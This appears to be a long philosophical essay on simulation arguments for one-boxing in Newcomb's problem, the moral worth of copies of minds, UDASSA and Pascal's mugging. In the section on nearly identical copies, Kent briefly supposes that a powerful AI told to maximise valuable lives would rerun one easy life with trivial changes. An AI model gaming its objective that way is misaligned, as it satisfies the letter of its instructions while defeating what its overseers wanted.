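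The same reader remarked that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to find out who accepted it. This seems right, and it limits the argument, because someone who made up their mind years ago is easy to predict and has little reason to suspect that anyone is simulating them. A predictor needs a detailed copy only of people who are still undecided, or who might change their minds for some odd reason when they face the boxes.

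Hanson also commented on the post, calling the problem a standard case of time-inconsistency, in which the best disposition to have just before the predictor collects its last data differs from the best act at the moment of choice. Aaronson agreed, and replied that the puzzle is strange because those two moments are supposed to be identical. If the predictor's last piece of data is the copy's decision, choosers cannot tell which of the two moments they are in. Aaronson restated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) and drew the lesson for causal theorists that a chooser who is the simulation affects the prediction in an ordinary causal way.

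### Neal's version and the sum

Neal had the idea first, in a paper that *Mind* rejected in about 1986. He eventually published it in a few paragraphs of his 2006 paper on anthropic puzzles, as an example of the danger of fantastic assumptions. The danger is that readers of a thought experiment accept something far beyond present technology, then reason as if nothing else had changed. Here the fantastic assumption is the predictor's accuracy. Neal argued that the only plausible way to achieve it is to measure the chooser's brain in great detail and simulate the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view, that creates another conscious being, and the chooser cannot know that he or she is not that being. Anyone who thinks the predictor could work without a simulation should at least hint at how, and Nozick had already ruled out influence backwards in time.

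Lewis (1979) had come close to this idea in *Prisoners’ Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, where he wrote that the predictor might work by watching a replica of the chooser. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, or a pattern of bits in a computer. But Lewis took both boxes, and *When to take one box, when to take two* remarks that he showed no sign of wondering whether he might be the replica.

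If the predictor certainly runs one copy, and nothing tells the chooser which of the two he or she is, the probability of each is 1/2. A chooser who is the original loses $1,000 by taking one box. A chooser who is the copy causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box by "taking" one. Cooper and colleagues give the resulting advantage of one box under CDT:

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

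The odds do not have to be even. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001. The copy also does not have to assume anything about what the original will do, because the original receives the extra $1,000,000 whether he or she then takes one box or both. The expected gain of $499,500 at even odds is half the $999,000 difference between what people who take one box and people who take both go home with, because it measures the effect of only one of the two decisions, the copy's and the original's.

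The decision is also stable, unlike the one in Bostrom's puzzle, where leaning towards one box was evidence that the predictor had already moved. The copy leans the same way as the original, so choosers can't tell from their own leaning which of the two they are. The copy also decides before the predictor fills the box, so the argument doesn't require backward causation, as a reply in the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a later essay making the same case, points out.

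Neal thought this also answered the argument that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. If the chooser is the copy, the friend may not really be there, but only be part of the simulation. If the friend is there and understands the situation, the friend will advise taking one box.

### Conditioning on everything except who one is

The sum requires a probability of being the copy, and most of Neal's 2006 paper is about how to find such probabilities. Neal's method is to condition only on the fact that somebody has all of one's memories. He called it "full non-indexical conditioning" because it leaves out the "indexical" fact that these memories are one's *own*.

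Neal introduced it with an everyday example. You are one of *N* subjects in an experiment, and you initially think every value of *N* from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. Suppose you conditioned only on the fact that *some* subject got this sequence. The chance of that is 12.5 percent with one subject and about 93 percent with twenty, so you would think twenty subjects about seven times as probable as one. That conclusion is wrong, because you were bound to get some sequence, and this one is no more informative about *N* than any other.

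The mistake is to leave out most of what you know. You know that the subject who got this sequence has your age, hair, schooling and tastes. The chance that any given subject fits the whole description is tiny, so the chance that one of them does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are therefore twenty times as probable as one. Reasoning from the fact that *you* were recruited gives the same answer, since twenty subjects give you twenty times the chance of being picked. Your memories already identify you so precisely that knowing "I am this subject" adds no further information.

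The method treats copies in the same way. In the earlier example, a coin leads to one copy of you if it lands tails and none if it lands heads. Neal observed that Sleeping Beauty's two wakings would never be exactly alike, since a fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. The same would presumably be true of an original and a copy. Let *e* be the very small chance that a given one of them has exactly the experience you are having now. On heads, the chance that somebody has it is *e*. On tails, either the original or the copy could have it, so the chance is 2*e* − *e*², very nearly twice as large. The probability of heads therefore falls to 1/3, and the odds of being the copy are the same as under thirding.

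Neal tested the answer on a case without drugs or copies. A sailor who visits a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If it lands heads, he will choose the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child and know all this, but not which port comes first. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. If you look in the guidebook and find your port first, the probability rises to 1/2, as Beauty's credence in heads does when she learns that it is Monday. Nobody is likely to find these answers strange. Beauty's two wakings resemble each other more than half-siblings do, but it is hard to say why that should matter.

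If the copy's experiences were *bound* to match the original's in every detail, running the copy would not add a second opportunity for your experience to occur, and the probability of heads would stay at 1/2. The method would also give no odds on being the copy, because no experience would distinguish the two. Neal considered such a perfect match arguably impossible. Whether the match is perfect makes little difference to the calculation in Newcomb's problem. Small differences don't affect it as long as they give no clue to which person is which, and if there were none, the rule that Elga applied to Beauty's two tails wakings would still make the odds even.

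### One-boxing without a copy

*Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006), published the same year as Neal's paper, defended taking one box with an argument that works even for someone certain of being the original. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* explains the idea with an example. If the universe is deterministic, its total state a billion years ago either was or was not one from which the laws of physics lead to Drescher raising his right hand today. If he would like it to have been such a state, he need only raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. But he can't reasonably raise his hand without expecting the past to have been that way, so in his view he has as much choice about that fact as about raising his hand.

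On this account, choosing means working out what *would be* the case if one did each available act, and doing the act with the best result. An act can be connected with a result without causing it. Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the chooser's surroundings and runs a fast simulation, as Neal's does, but his argument does not depend on whether the simulation is conscious. If the chooser were to take one box, the earlier state would have been one that leads to that choice, the predictor would have found that out, and the million would be in the box. Drescher advises taking one box even if both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million.

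According to Cooper and colleagues, a chooser who may be a copy influences either the prediction or what the original takes, but never both, whereas Drescher's chooser has a kind of influence on both. Drescher's chooser compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, so taking one box is better by the full $999,000. His argument does not require a theory of consciousness, a probability of being a copy, or an assumption about what a copy wants.

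Drescher does need an account of when something "would be" the case, and he admits that the talk offers none. The account would have to cover the hand and the box without also covering the smoker with the bad gene. If the smoker were to abstain, the distant past would have been different too, perhaps in a way that led to no gene. Drescher describes the theory in his book as a modified evidentialism, and a causal theorist will want to know whether the modification excludes this case. The simulation argument avoids the problem because nobody supposes that the smoker might be a copy whose abstaining gives the original a different gene.

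### What the copy wants

The calculation assumes that the copy values the original's million exactly as the original would. Aaronson didn't mention this assumption in his post, but he wrote in a reply to a reader that even a simulated chooser's goal is "by assumption" to maximize what the person in the real world earns. Neal gave it half a sentence, supposing that the simulated chooser has sympathy for the real one or had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity.

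With a care weight of *c*, the advantage of taking one box at even odds is ½ × *c* × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000. This is positive if *c* is more than 1/1000, so even slight concern for the original is enough. With no concern, only the $1,000 counts, and a causal theorist should take both boxes. The copy of such a person also takes both, so the original finds the opaque box empty. Before the simulation, the original therefore has a good reason to hope that the copy will care. But this gives the copy no reason to care, since it gets nothing either way and the predictor will presumably switch it off. The charity is an easier case, because someone can want it to have the money without caring who hands it over. Neal did not properly defend the premise about sympathy until 2026.

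One of Aaronson's readers thought it would be better to take one box as the copy so that the original could take both. A copy that knew it was the copy might do that, but the chooser doesn't know which it is, and whatever reasoning leads the copy to take one box will lead the original to do the same.

### What the predictor tells the copy

In the usual story, an honest predictor tells the chooser that the opaque box is already either full or empty. If the predictor works by simulation, it has to tell the copy the same thing, and at that point the statement is false. Critics in later online discussions objected that the argument therefore depends on the copy believing a lie. If the predictor told the copy the truth instead, the copy would know it was a copy. It would no longer be in the original's position, so its choice would be poor evidence of what the original will do.

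However, a chooser who knows how the predictor works need not believe the announcement. The original and the copy both hear it, so hearing it isn't evidence of being either one, and the odds stay even. The predictor can also avoid lying by telling both that either it is simulating them now to learn their choice or it has already done so and prepared the box. That statement is true for both, and under CDT, taking one box is still better by $499,500 for a chooser who cares about the original.

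The honest wording changes the problem, because the chooser is no longer sure that the contents of the box are settled. *When to take one box, when to take two* grants that doubt about being a simulation may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, and concludes that a nearly perfect predictor is impossible under those rules. A causal theorist who wants to take both boxes against such a predictor therefore has to describe one that does not create a conscious copy of the chooser.

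A reader of Aaronson's post took the worry about honesty further, arguing that nobody in a simulated world can commit to anything, since whoever runs it can wait for the choice and fill the boxes afterwards. The simplest explanation of a perfect record would then be that the predictor cheats. Aaronson replied that the money that matters is in the real world, where boxes obey the ordinary laws of physics. But the chooser has only the predictor's word for that as well. There may be no original and no money, a possibility that Neal later said would be a major concern for anyone who really faced such a predictor. This possibility reduces the advantage of taking one box but gives no reason to take two, because the choice affects nothing if there is no original. A chooser who thought it equally likely that they were the original, the copy of a real person, or a copy with no original would still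 expect taking one box to yield $333,000 more than taking two.

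## 2006 to 2010: How much an identical or similar copy counts

These calculations assume that the copy resembles the original in three ways. The chooser can't tell which of the two he or she is, both make the same choice, and the copy wants the original to have the money. A good enough brain scan would normally produce all three likenesses, but each supports a different step of the argument, and a copy can have some without the others.

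### Same evidence, same choice, same concern

Suppose Maria considers three others. The first is the copy that the foundation ran last night, but with a fault in the program that made its hand move at random in the last second. Until then it had all of Maria's memories and saw the same room, so she could be that copy, and it counts towards *p*. But what it did with the note is no evidence of what she will do. The second is a ten-line program that an accountant at the foundation wrote after reading Maria's bank statements. Its answer always matches her choice, but it has no experiences, so she can't be the program and nothing can go well or badly for it. The third is Maria herself next month. The later Maria will know what day it is and may be greedier, but Maria cares about her more than about almost anyone.

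The odds that Maria is the copy therefore depend on whether she and the copy share the same evidence. If they also choose alike, that affects what her choice reveals or, in some later theories, how many copies she is choosing for at once. Other writers have asked whether any prediction that matches a choice should count as the chooser. How much Maria and a copy should care about each other depends instead on what they value in themselves.

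The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning that a later person's memories, intentions and character follow on from one's own. The Stanford lecture notes *Never forget where you came from* summarize his conclusion that a copy of me is not me, but that I have just as much reason for special concern about it as about my own future self. In one of Parfit's cases, a scanner leaves a traveller alive but close to death while a copy lives on elsewhere. Maria's copy is in much the same position as the traveller, since the engineers will soon switch it off while the original lives on. If Parfit is right, the copy's care weight should be close to 1.

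In *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, Labukt (2025) argues that one should have no egoistic concern for a replica, a person who results from a complete and sudden replacement of one's matter. Because the body also replaces its matter, though more slowly, Labukt concludes that we have little or no basis for long-term egoistic concern even about ourselves. This position is consistent, but few people will want to give up concern for their own old age to deny it to a copy. Even on Labukt's view, Maria's copy might feel ordinary kindness towards the original, and very slight concern is enough to make leaving the note the better choice.

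### Whether running a mind twice doubles the experience

To count separately, a copy must also have an experience of its own. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or only one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defended Duplication. The question leaves open how many persons there are. Bostrom argued that it is more than a question about words because the answer affects what we should do and what we can know.

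Suppose somebody could copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. Bostrom thought it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact match of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. On Unification, nobody could then add to the pain or pleasure that exists.

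The argument about knowledge also uses an infinite universe. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will get a reading of 3.1 degrees even if the true figure is 2.7. Our reading is good evidence because readings of 2.7 are far more common if that figure is correct. But on Unification each possible experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones. Bostrom added that on Unification a person's brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

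Bostrom could find only one defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching parts of the brains, one at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of these brains, you did not move at any step, yet you ended up at the other end. Zuboff inferred that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replied that there is one stream of experience at each end throughout. This seems right, since the puzzle is about where you are, not how many experiences there are.

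Functionalism provides a better argument for Unification. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent notes that if only information processing matters to consciousness, the number of machines doing the same processing arguably should not matter. It is also hard to say what counts as one machine. If we think of every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, we could count the computer as two computers.

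Bostrom had considered dividing a computer in this way. First, somebody imagines a plane running along the middle of every wire, which changes nothing. They then put a thin insulating sheet where the plane was, and finally move the two halves apart. Bostrom argued that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because only then could one half respond to a different input without affecting the other. This gives a usable rule for counting experiences, but it is still odd that the insulation should create a second pain, since by assumption no current was crossing the plane before.

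As a further consequence of the rule, Bostrom concluded that experience can come in fractional amounts, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as one person in pain is less pain than two. Suppose each component of a computer has only a 99 percent chance of responding correctly, but by luck they all do so throughout a run of a conscious program. As the components become less reliable, the machine gradually changes from running the program to producing the right pattern by chance. Bostrom thought it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. If credence about who one is should follow the amount of experience, someone unsure whether they are the original or a 0.85 copy should assign a probability of 0.85/1.85, or 46 percent, to being the copy.

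Bruno (2008), a contributor to an online mailing list, dismissed the argument from an infinite universe as wishful thinking, and argued that ethics still applies because some histories are rarer than others. Bostrom showed that Unification has unwelcome consequences, which are a reason to doubt it but don't prove it false. Duplication doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an infinite universe contains infinitely many pains both before and after one more is added. Anyone who wants to compare totals needs a further rule, such as counting within larger and larger regions of space.

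Unification would also change the odds of being a copy. An exact copy would add no further experience that could be one's own, so thirders would have to make the same exception for exact copies that Neal does.

### A hundred copies or one

Someone can accept that a second copy has a second experience and still think it adds little of value. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tested this with a choice. Everyone on Earth turns out to be living in a simulation, which 100 computers far apart in the universe are running in perfect step. The copies never interact, and they stay identical because the program and its inputs are the same. The organization that maintains the computers has almost run out of money and offers two options:

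- A: It shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.
- B: It bets its remaining money at 99 to 1. With a 1 percent chance it can keep all 100 running, and otherwise it must shut down every one.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so a utilitarian who values each copy separately and adds up the results is indifferent. Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would too, on the intuition that losing extra copies matters little as long as one remains. Dai saw the same intuition in the low value people place on a universe filled with identical copies of one blissful mind. Dai did not know how to fit this intuition into utilitarianism and posed it as an open problem.

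Some readers attributed the preference for A to ordinary caution about risk. But people are usually cautious with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. Similar caution about copies would make sense only if extra copies had diminishing value, which is what Dai wanted explained. Another reader attributed the preference to self-interest, which an impartial moral theory should ignore. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because each copy has a 1 percent chance of surviving under either option, so someone who cared only about their own copy would be indifferent too. To prefer A, a person has to put some value on the survival of someone just like them.

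A harder objection is that other copies may exist elsewhere. If a richer organization is certain to keep another 50 running, Option A's guarantee seems to add nothing, and indifference between A and B looks reasonable. The reader who raised this thought that other copies of our universe do exist somewhere, so he accepted that indifference. He then tested the conclusion with a third option, in which the first organization turns off all its computers and spends the money on a good time. This still seemed much worse than A or B, although copies elsewhere would survive. That is a real problem for the view that extra copies are worth nothing, because on that view the value of a whole world would depend on whether a duplicate existed too far away for anyone to know about.

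Some readers did not share Dai's intuition. One, writing thirteen years later, thought B was obviously right, since killing 99 people for certain is worse than gambling on a chance to save them all. Another found it natural that 100 copies have 100 times as much experience, and thought it unfair to demand proof of this for copies when nobody demands it for strangers.

Counting every copy at full value also has strange results. In one reader's example, an AI can pay 10 units to see a film it values at 100. Or it can pay 1,000 units for the cinema to copy it ten thousand times, show every copy the film, and merge the copies back into one. If every copy counts in full, the second offer is worth a million units to the AI. The reader thought a sane AI would refuse that offer.

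Another proposal aims to stop people from multiplying their votes by copying themselves. Each person receives one vote and one unit of moral weight at birth and must share both with any later copies. This is sensible for elections but much less sensible for suffering, because it would make torturing one of a million copies only a millionth as bad as torturing someone with no copies.

Kent separates two forms of the intuition. *Replication futility* is the view that repeating a life adds nothing, and *replication inferiority* is the weaker view that it adds less than a new life would. In his example, a group of 21-year-olds are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. Programmers can either run the same simulated life *N* times for one of them, Alice, or give *N* different people one simulated life each. Repeating Alice's life would probably be cheaper, because it needs only one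 scan.

An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because the eater has had enough oranges. This usual reason for diminishing value doesn't apply to copies of Alice, because no copy remembers the others. Kent still felt that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year of simulated life, but hardly more grateful to learn that the same year would also run elsewhere. He also suggested that it may seem unfair to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none. That would explain preferring *N* people to *N* Alices, but it is no reason to think a second Alice is worth less when nobody else could be saved in her place.

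Kent finds some support for futility in Parfit's case of a person who divides into two successors. Parfit noted that the successors would live twice as many years between them, but still concluded that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival, so the doubling apparently mattered little to him. The case is suggestive at most, because the two successors live different lives in the same world.

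### From identical to similar

If exact copies add little, nearly exact ones must add little too. Kent imagines simulated lives that differ only because a dot in the field of vision is briefly the wrong shade, once or twice in a lifetime. It would be very odd if such differences turned one life's worth of value into a hundred. It would also be dangerous to tell a powerful AI that they do if its instructions are to create as many valuable lives as possible, because it could run a single easy life again and again with trivial changes. The difficulty is deciding how similar lives must be for extra copies to add little.

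In the discussion of Dai's post, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described three ways of treating copies that have begun to diverge. The simplest is to count them as separate people as soon as they differ, which gives the misplaced dot far too much importance. Another is to count each copy by how much new information is needed to describe it once the first has been described. Only extreme eccentrics would then count as complete people, because ordinary people have a lot in common. Armstrong preferred a compromise in which the second copy's value rises with its difference from the first, up to the value of one full person.

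One reader called the ceiling arbitrary and asked whether there could be a big difference between two people just below it and two just above it. Armstrong answered that there isn't, because the value never jumps and only stops rising. He chose the ceiling partly for its practical effects, because treating some humans as worth more than others has little theoretical benefit and is very dangerous in practice. However, he allowed special status for extremely unusual minds and for the last few members of a species.

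Another problem with measuring value by information is that a cloud of gas at an even temperature takes an enormous amount of information to describe exactly, yet nobody thinks it valuable. Supporters of the measure liked that it explained why one might save the last spotted owls before adding a ten-billionth human. It also fits an example in which somebody has to kill eight of ten people, nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and surely should not choose the eight at random. But difference seems to matter only between things that are already worth something, such as lives.

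An invented formula, which none of these writers proposed, makes the size of a discount easier to see. Let *s* be the similarity between any two of *n* people, from 0 for people with nothing relevant in common to 1 for exact copies. Suppose that together they count as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *s*)

people. Statisticians use the same expression to work out how many independent measurements a set of correlated ones is worth. The last column of the table applies it to Dai's choice, where option A saves one person for certain.

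| Similarity | What 100 copies count as | Expected value of option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 people | 1 person |
| 0.5 | 1.98 people | 0.02 people |
| 1 | 1 person | 0.01 people |

With no discount the two options are equal, and with a full discount A is a hundred times better. This form of discount is severe. In the middle row, where similarity is 0.5, a hundred people count for less than two, and no number of people can count for more than two. Even if any two humans had a similarity of only 0.01, all eight billion people would count as about 100. That is absurd, so the formula needs something like Armstrong's ceiling, which would make *s* zero for any two people who differ as much as ordinary humans do.

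Kent doubts that a ceiling will always prevent the problem. If possible lives form a space of limited size, with a distance between any two lives, then some lives in a large enough population must be close together, just as some people in a crowded enough room must stand within a metre of each other. Kent allows that the necessary population may be larger than the universe can hold, or that lives may not form such a space. For people alive now, he thinks it is plausible and perhaps wise to treat all differences as infinite.

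### A poll, a grenade and the many worlds

In June 2010, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as Roko polled its readers on how much they valued copies of themselves. Roko asked how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe, under a harsh taskmaster, to have one more copy of themselves in a separate world that never interacted with theirs. The poll covered both copies that stay identical and copies that only have the same chances of various futures. In *MWI, copies and probability*, Roko (2010) reported an "overwhelming opinion" that neither kind had much value, but gave no vote counts.

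The comments on the poll, *What value extra copies*, show several flaws in it. Readers who thought a copy would be bad could not vote that way. One respondent voted before noticing that the copy would never interact with anyone in this world. Another pointed out that Roko's set-up copied a whole world of people, so the votes were not only about copies of oneself. The voters were also self-selected readers of a single forum.

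The few who wanted copies disagreed about how much a copy mattered. One would dig for a day to get a first copy and perhaps a couple of hours for the next, while another would dig as long for a copy as to save his own life. Roko recalled that Hanson had been extremely keen to have many copies of himself, but this does not show how much Hanson valued each one.

Roko thought the majority view had an absurd consequence if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, in separate branches of the world. Suppose someone throws a grenade with a quantum detonator at you. In half of the branches it kills you instantly, and in the other half it gives you $100. If you survive and place no value on copies you can't interact with, it seems you should thank the thrower for the money. Roko took this as a reason to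 care about copies.

Dai replied that many people have three intuitions that cannot all be right: extra copies in other quantum branches have value, extra copies elsewhere in space do not, and there is no good reason to treat the two differently. But another reader noted that a grenade with an ordinary random detonator would be just as unwelcome, even though no copies would exist. People mind the risk to their own future. This seems to be the best answer to Roko, because it explains the reaction to the grenade without assuming that anyone values copies who exist alongside them.

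Discounting identical copies causes problems if there are many worlds. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* gives the example of a bet that wins a dollar in 99 out of 100 parallel worlds and loses a dollar in the other. If the 99 winners are identical and so count only once, the bet is no better than a coin toss. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* questions, because of a similar tension, whether someone who ignores the number of copies can also accept many worlds. Applying the discount only among copies within one branch, and weighting the branches by their quantum probabilities, solves the problem but gives up the idea that all copies matter in the same way.

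### Weighting copies by how easily they can be located

A different approach, UDASSA (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), gives every observer-moment a weight that need not depend on counting. Dai originated the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney, Hanson's critic on simulations, later wrote brief explanations of it.

The universal distribution gives higher probability to simpler hypotheses. If a general-purpose computer runs random bits as its program, each additional bit in a given program halves the chance of hitting on it, so a program of *L* bits has a weight of 2^−*L*. In UDASSA, the probability of being a particular observer-moment is proportional to the total weight of all the programs that output its experiences. Supporters usually assume that the shortest such program has two parts, one that computes a world and one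 that finds the observer in it. If one observer's location takes three fewer bits to describe than another's in the same world, that observer has eight times the weight.

This approach is attractive partly because the weights can have a finite total even in an infinite world, where simple counting fails. Some supporters also hope that a mind on a computer with thicker wires will have more weight because it is easier to find. Splitting the wires lengthwise, as in Bostrom's example, might then divide the existing weight between two computers instead of suddenly doubling it.

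Dai later rejected UDASSA. In a later discussion, Dai described a case that shows a difficulty for any attempt to base choices on the probability of being a particular copy. In each round, a man called A gets two new copies, B and C. None of the three knows which he is, and each bets either that he is A or that he isn't. Every correct bet earns a cake, which a fresh copy of the winner eats so that nobody gets tired of cake. The experimenters then delete everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. After many rounds, A remembers having been A every time, which seems to favor betting on being A. But the three earn two cakes per round if they all bet against being A, and only one if they all bet on it.

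Another reader objected that deleting copies to change what the survivor remembers is cheating. If everyone who learns his label is counted, A's share is only a third. Dai argued that such frequencies may be irrelevant to the choice, which depends on whose cakes one cares about. Dai came to think that questions like "Which observer am I?" turn into questions about what one values. Other writers developed this idea in the following decade.

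The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA in 2021. He found the universal distribution appealing but doubted that it helps much with questions about who one is. Even among people with identical experiences, UDASSA makes you more likely to be one whose location is simpler to describe, and he saw no good reason to believe this or to care more about that person. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, and it isn't clear that the shortest program would have separate parts for the world and the observer. His main complaint was that nobody knows what UDASSA implies, because nobody knows what the shortest programs are.

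Suppose the foundation ran a thousand copies of Maria. If the program finds a copy by its coordinates in space and time, each copy has its own coordinates, and together they have about a thousand times the weight of one. If the program finds a copy by its number in the foundation's records, stating the number takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Each copy then has about a thousandth of the weight it would have alone, and all of them together have as much as one. Maria needs to know whether her copies count a thousand times or once, but she can't work that out from UDASSA unless somebody finds the shortest program.

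### Counting each perspective once

Some recent proposals draw on the distinction from the grenade case between copies who exist alongside you and people you may become. In *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?*, the researcher Tim Chan suggests that all observer-moments with indistinguishable experiences should have the same total value however many there are. Under this proposal, what matters about each type of moment is how it feels and which experiences are likely to follow it.

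Chan has since developed this into a view called Markov utilitarianism. The value of a type of moment *t* is

*V*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*t* → *t*′) × *V*(*t*′)

where *r*(*t*) is how good the moment feels, *P*(*t* → *t*′) is the chance that *t*′ comes next, and *γ* is a discount on the future. The sum runs over everything that might come next. To value the whole world, one adds up *V* over all distinct types of moment, counting each type once.

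Chan's view favors lives that get better, because a good later moment also counts in the value of the moments that lead to it. If a life has two moments worth 0 and then 10 on their own, and the future isn't discounted, their values are 10 and 10, which total 20. In the reverse order, the values are 10 and 0, which total 10. Running either life a hundred times doesn't change its total, since the types of moment and the probabilities of moving from one to another stay the same.

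The view also offers a reply to Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe. Even if every possible experience exists somewhere, people can still change how likely one experience is to follow another. For example, they can make a child's pain more or less likely to be followed by relief.

Chan's main argument concerns a case, described by the philosopher Tim Campbell, in which 1,000 people merge into a single being who suffers. A utilitarian who adds up experiences counts only one sufferer. Chan thinks each of the 1,000 people has a terrible future, which counts against the merger 1,000 times. Splitting has the opposite effect, because the copies share the chance of being the original person's future.

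Nearly identical copies are again the weak point. If each distinct perspective counts once, a single misplaced dot turns one perspective into two, which is the jump Kent wanted to rule out. Chan defends the view against this objection, but any rule that counts exact types will have such jumps unless it also includes a measure of similarity.

On this view, while Maria and her copy are exactly alike, they are a single type of moment with two possible futures. In one, the engineers switch her off, and in the other, she goes home with or without the grant. At even odds, leaving the note is worth half of $50,000 minus half of $100, just as it would be for a copy with a care weight of 1. Ordinary self-interest is therefore enough reason to leave the note, and the copy needs no special sympathy for the original.

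But if a fly lands on the table in only one of the rooms, there are two types of moment, and the copy may have no future of its own except being switched off. Chan leans towards the view that one moment continues another if it follows coherently from it, and so expects experience to continue even after a simulation ends. On that view, the copy might carry on as the original despite the fly. On Labukt's view it would not, and it would need some other reason to care about the grant.

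## 2007 to 2016: Discounting the chance of being unusually influential

Only one grant depends on Maria's choice, but other choices seem to affect billions of people, or far more. In 2007, in reply to a puzzle about a mugger, Hanson proposed that anyone who appears to face such a choice should doubt that so much depends on them.

### The mugger and the sum

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill *N* people, where *N* is unimaginably large. The universal distribution halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description, but this penalty is too weak here because a short description can pick out a gigantic number. The single word "googolplex" names 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which has more digits than the visible universe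 has atoms. As the stranger names larger numbers, *N* grows much faster than the probability of his story falls, so someone who maximizes expected value will eventually pay.

Some readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people if he *does* get the money, so the two risks cancel. This works only if they cancel exactly. If his words make one outcome even slightly more likely than the other, *N* multiplies the difference and the threat still outweighs everything else.

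Hanson suggested looking at the person who receives the threat. If a world contains *N* people, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives. At most a few can, so the chance of being one of them should fall roughly as 1/*N*.

Suppose you give one chance in a billion to the stranger's story, and he threatens 20 quadrillion people, a figure that *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses to explain Hanson's reply. Without the discount, paying saves an expected 20 million lives. With it, the expected number is

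10⁻⁹ × (1/*N*) × *N* = 10⁻⁹

The *N*'s cancel, so five dollars saves a billionth of a life on average, or one life per $5 billion, however large a number the stranger names. Yudkowsky later allowed for the possibility that ten people share control over an outcome and that ten decisions settle one person's fate. This raises the chance to 100/*N*, but the *N*'s still cancel.

Hanson's discount differs from a low prior on strange stories. It applies only to the claim that *you* are the one on whom everything depends, so you may keep whatever credence you like in a being who runs our world. One reader asked whether a passer-by, who has no such power, could believe the stranger when the person he is mugging could not. The passer-by should be just as doubtful, since people within earshot of such a choice are nearly as rare as people who make it.

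The discount rests on an assumption about who one might have been. Suppose the foundation puts a green button in front of Maria that pays $100 to each of 1,000 strangers. If it has also run 1,000 copies of her whose buttons do nothing, her chance of having the working button is 1/1,001, and she can expect to help about one stranger by pressing it. But if there are no copies and the strangers are at home with no buttons, Maria can tell that she is not one of them. A reader of the original post pointed out that the mugger can likewise add that his *N* victims all know they are powerless. In such cases, the discount applies only if Maria reasons as though she might have been any of the 1,001 people, so that finding herself at the button is a surprising coincidence.

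That is the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class. Thirding removes the discount, because once Maria has seen the button, there is exactly one person she might be, however many strangers there are. Another reader noted that building the discount into one's priors means accepting physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Under that argument, humanity's future population is probably not vast, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early.

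### Evidence too strong to ignore

Yudkowsky named the discount the "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), and described how it might go wrong. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You reply that the chance of your having so much influence is one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself, and people in the next street scream. Under the penalty, you may now believe that he runs the universe, but you still can't believe that your five dollars will save those lives, so you have to refuse. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one requires around a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits of evidence, and a brain takes in perhaps a million bits a second.

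The same reasoning can make someone reject ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagined a physicist who finds simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves, so we would have enormous influence if the equations were true. For that reason, her colleague says they must be false.

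Yudkowsky's first answer was that smaller improbabilities are easy to overcome. If the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and its future depends on the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth, he put the prior probability of being one of them at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around an ordinary room provides far more, because very few of those centuries contain such a sight.

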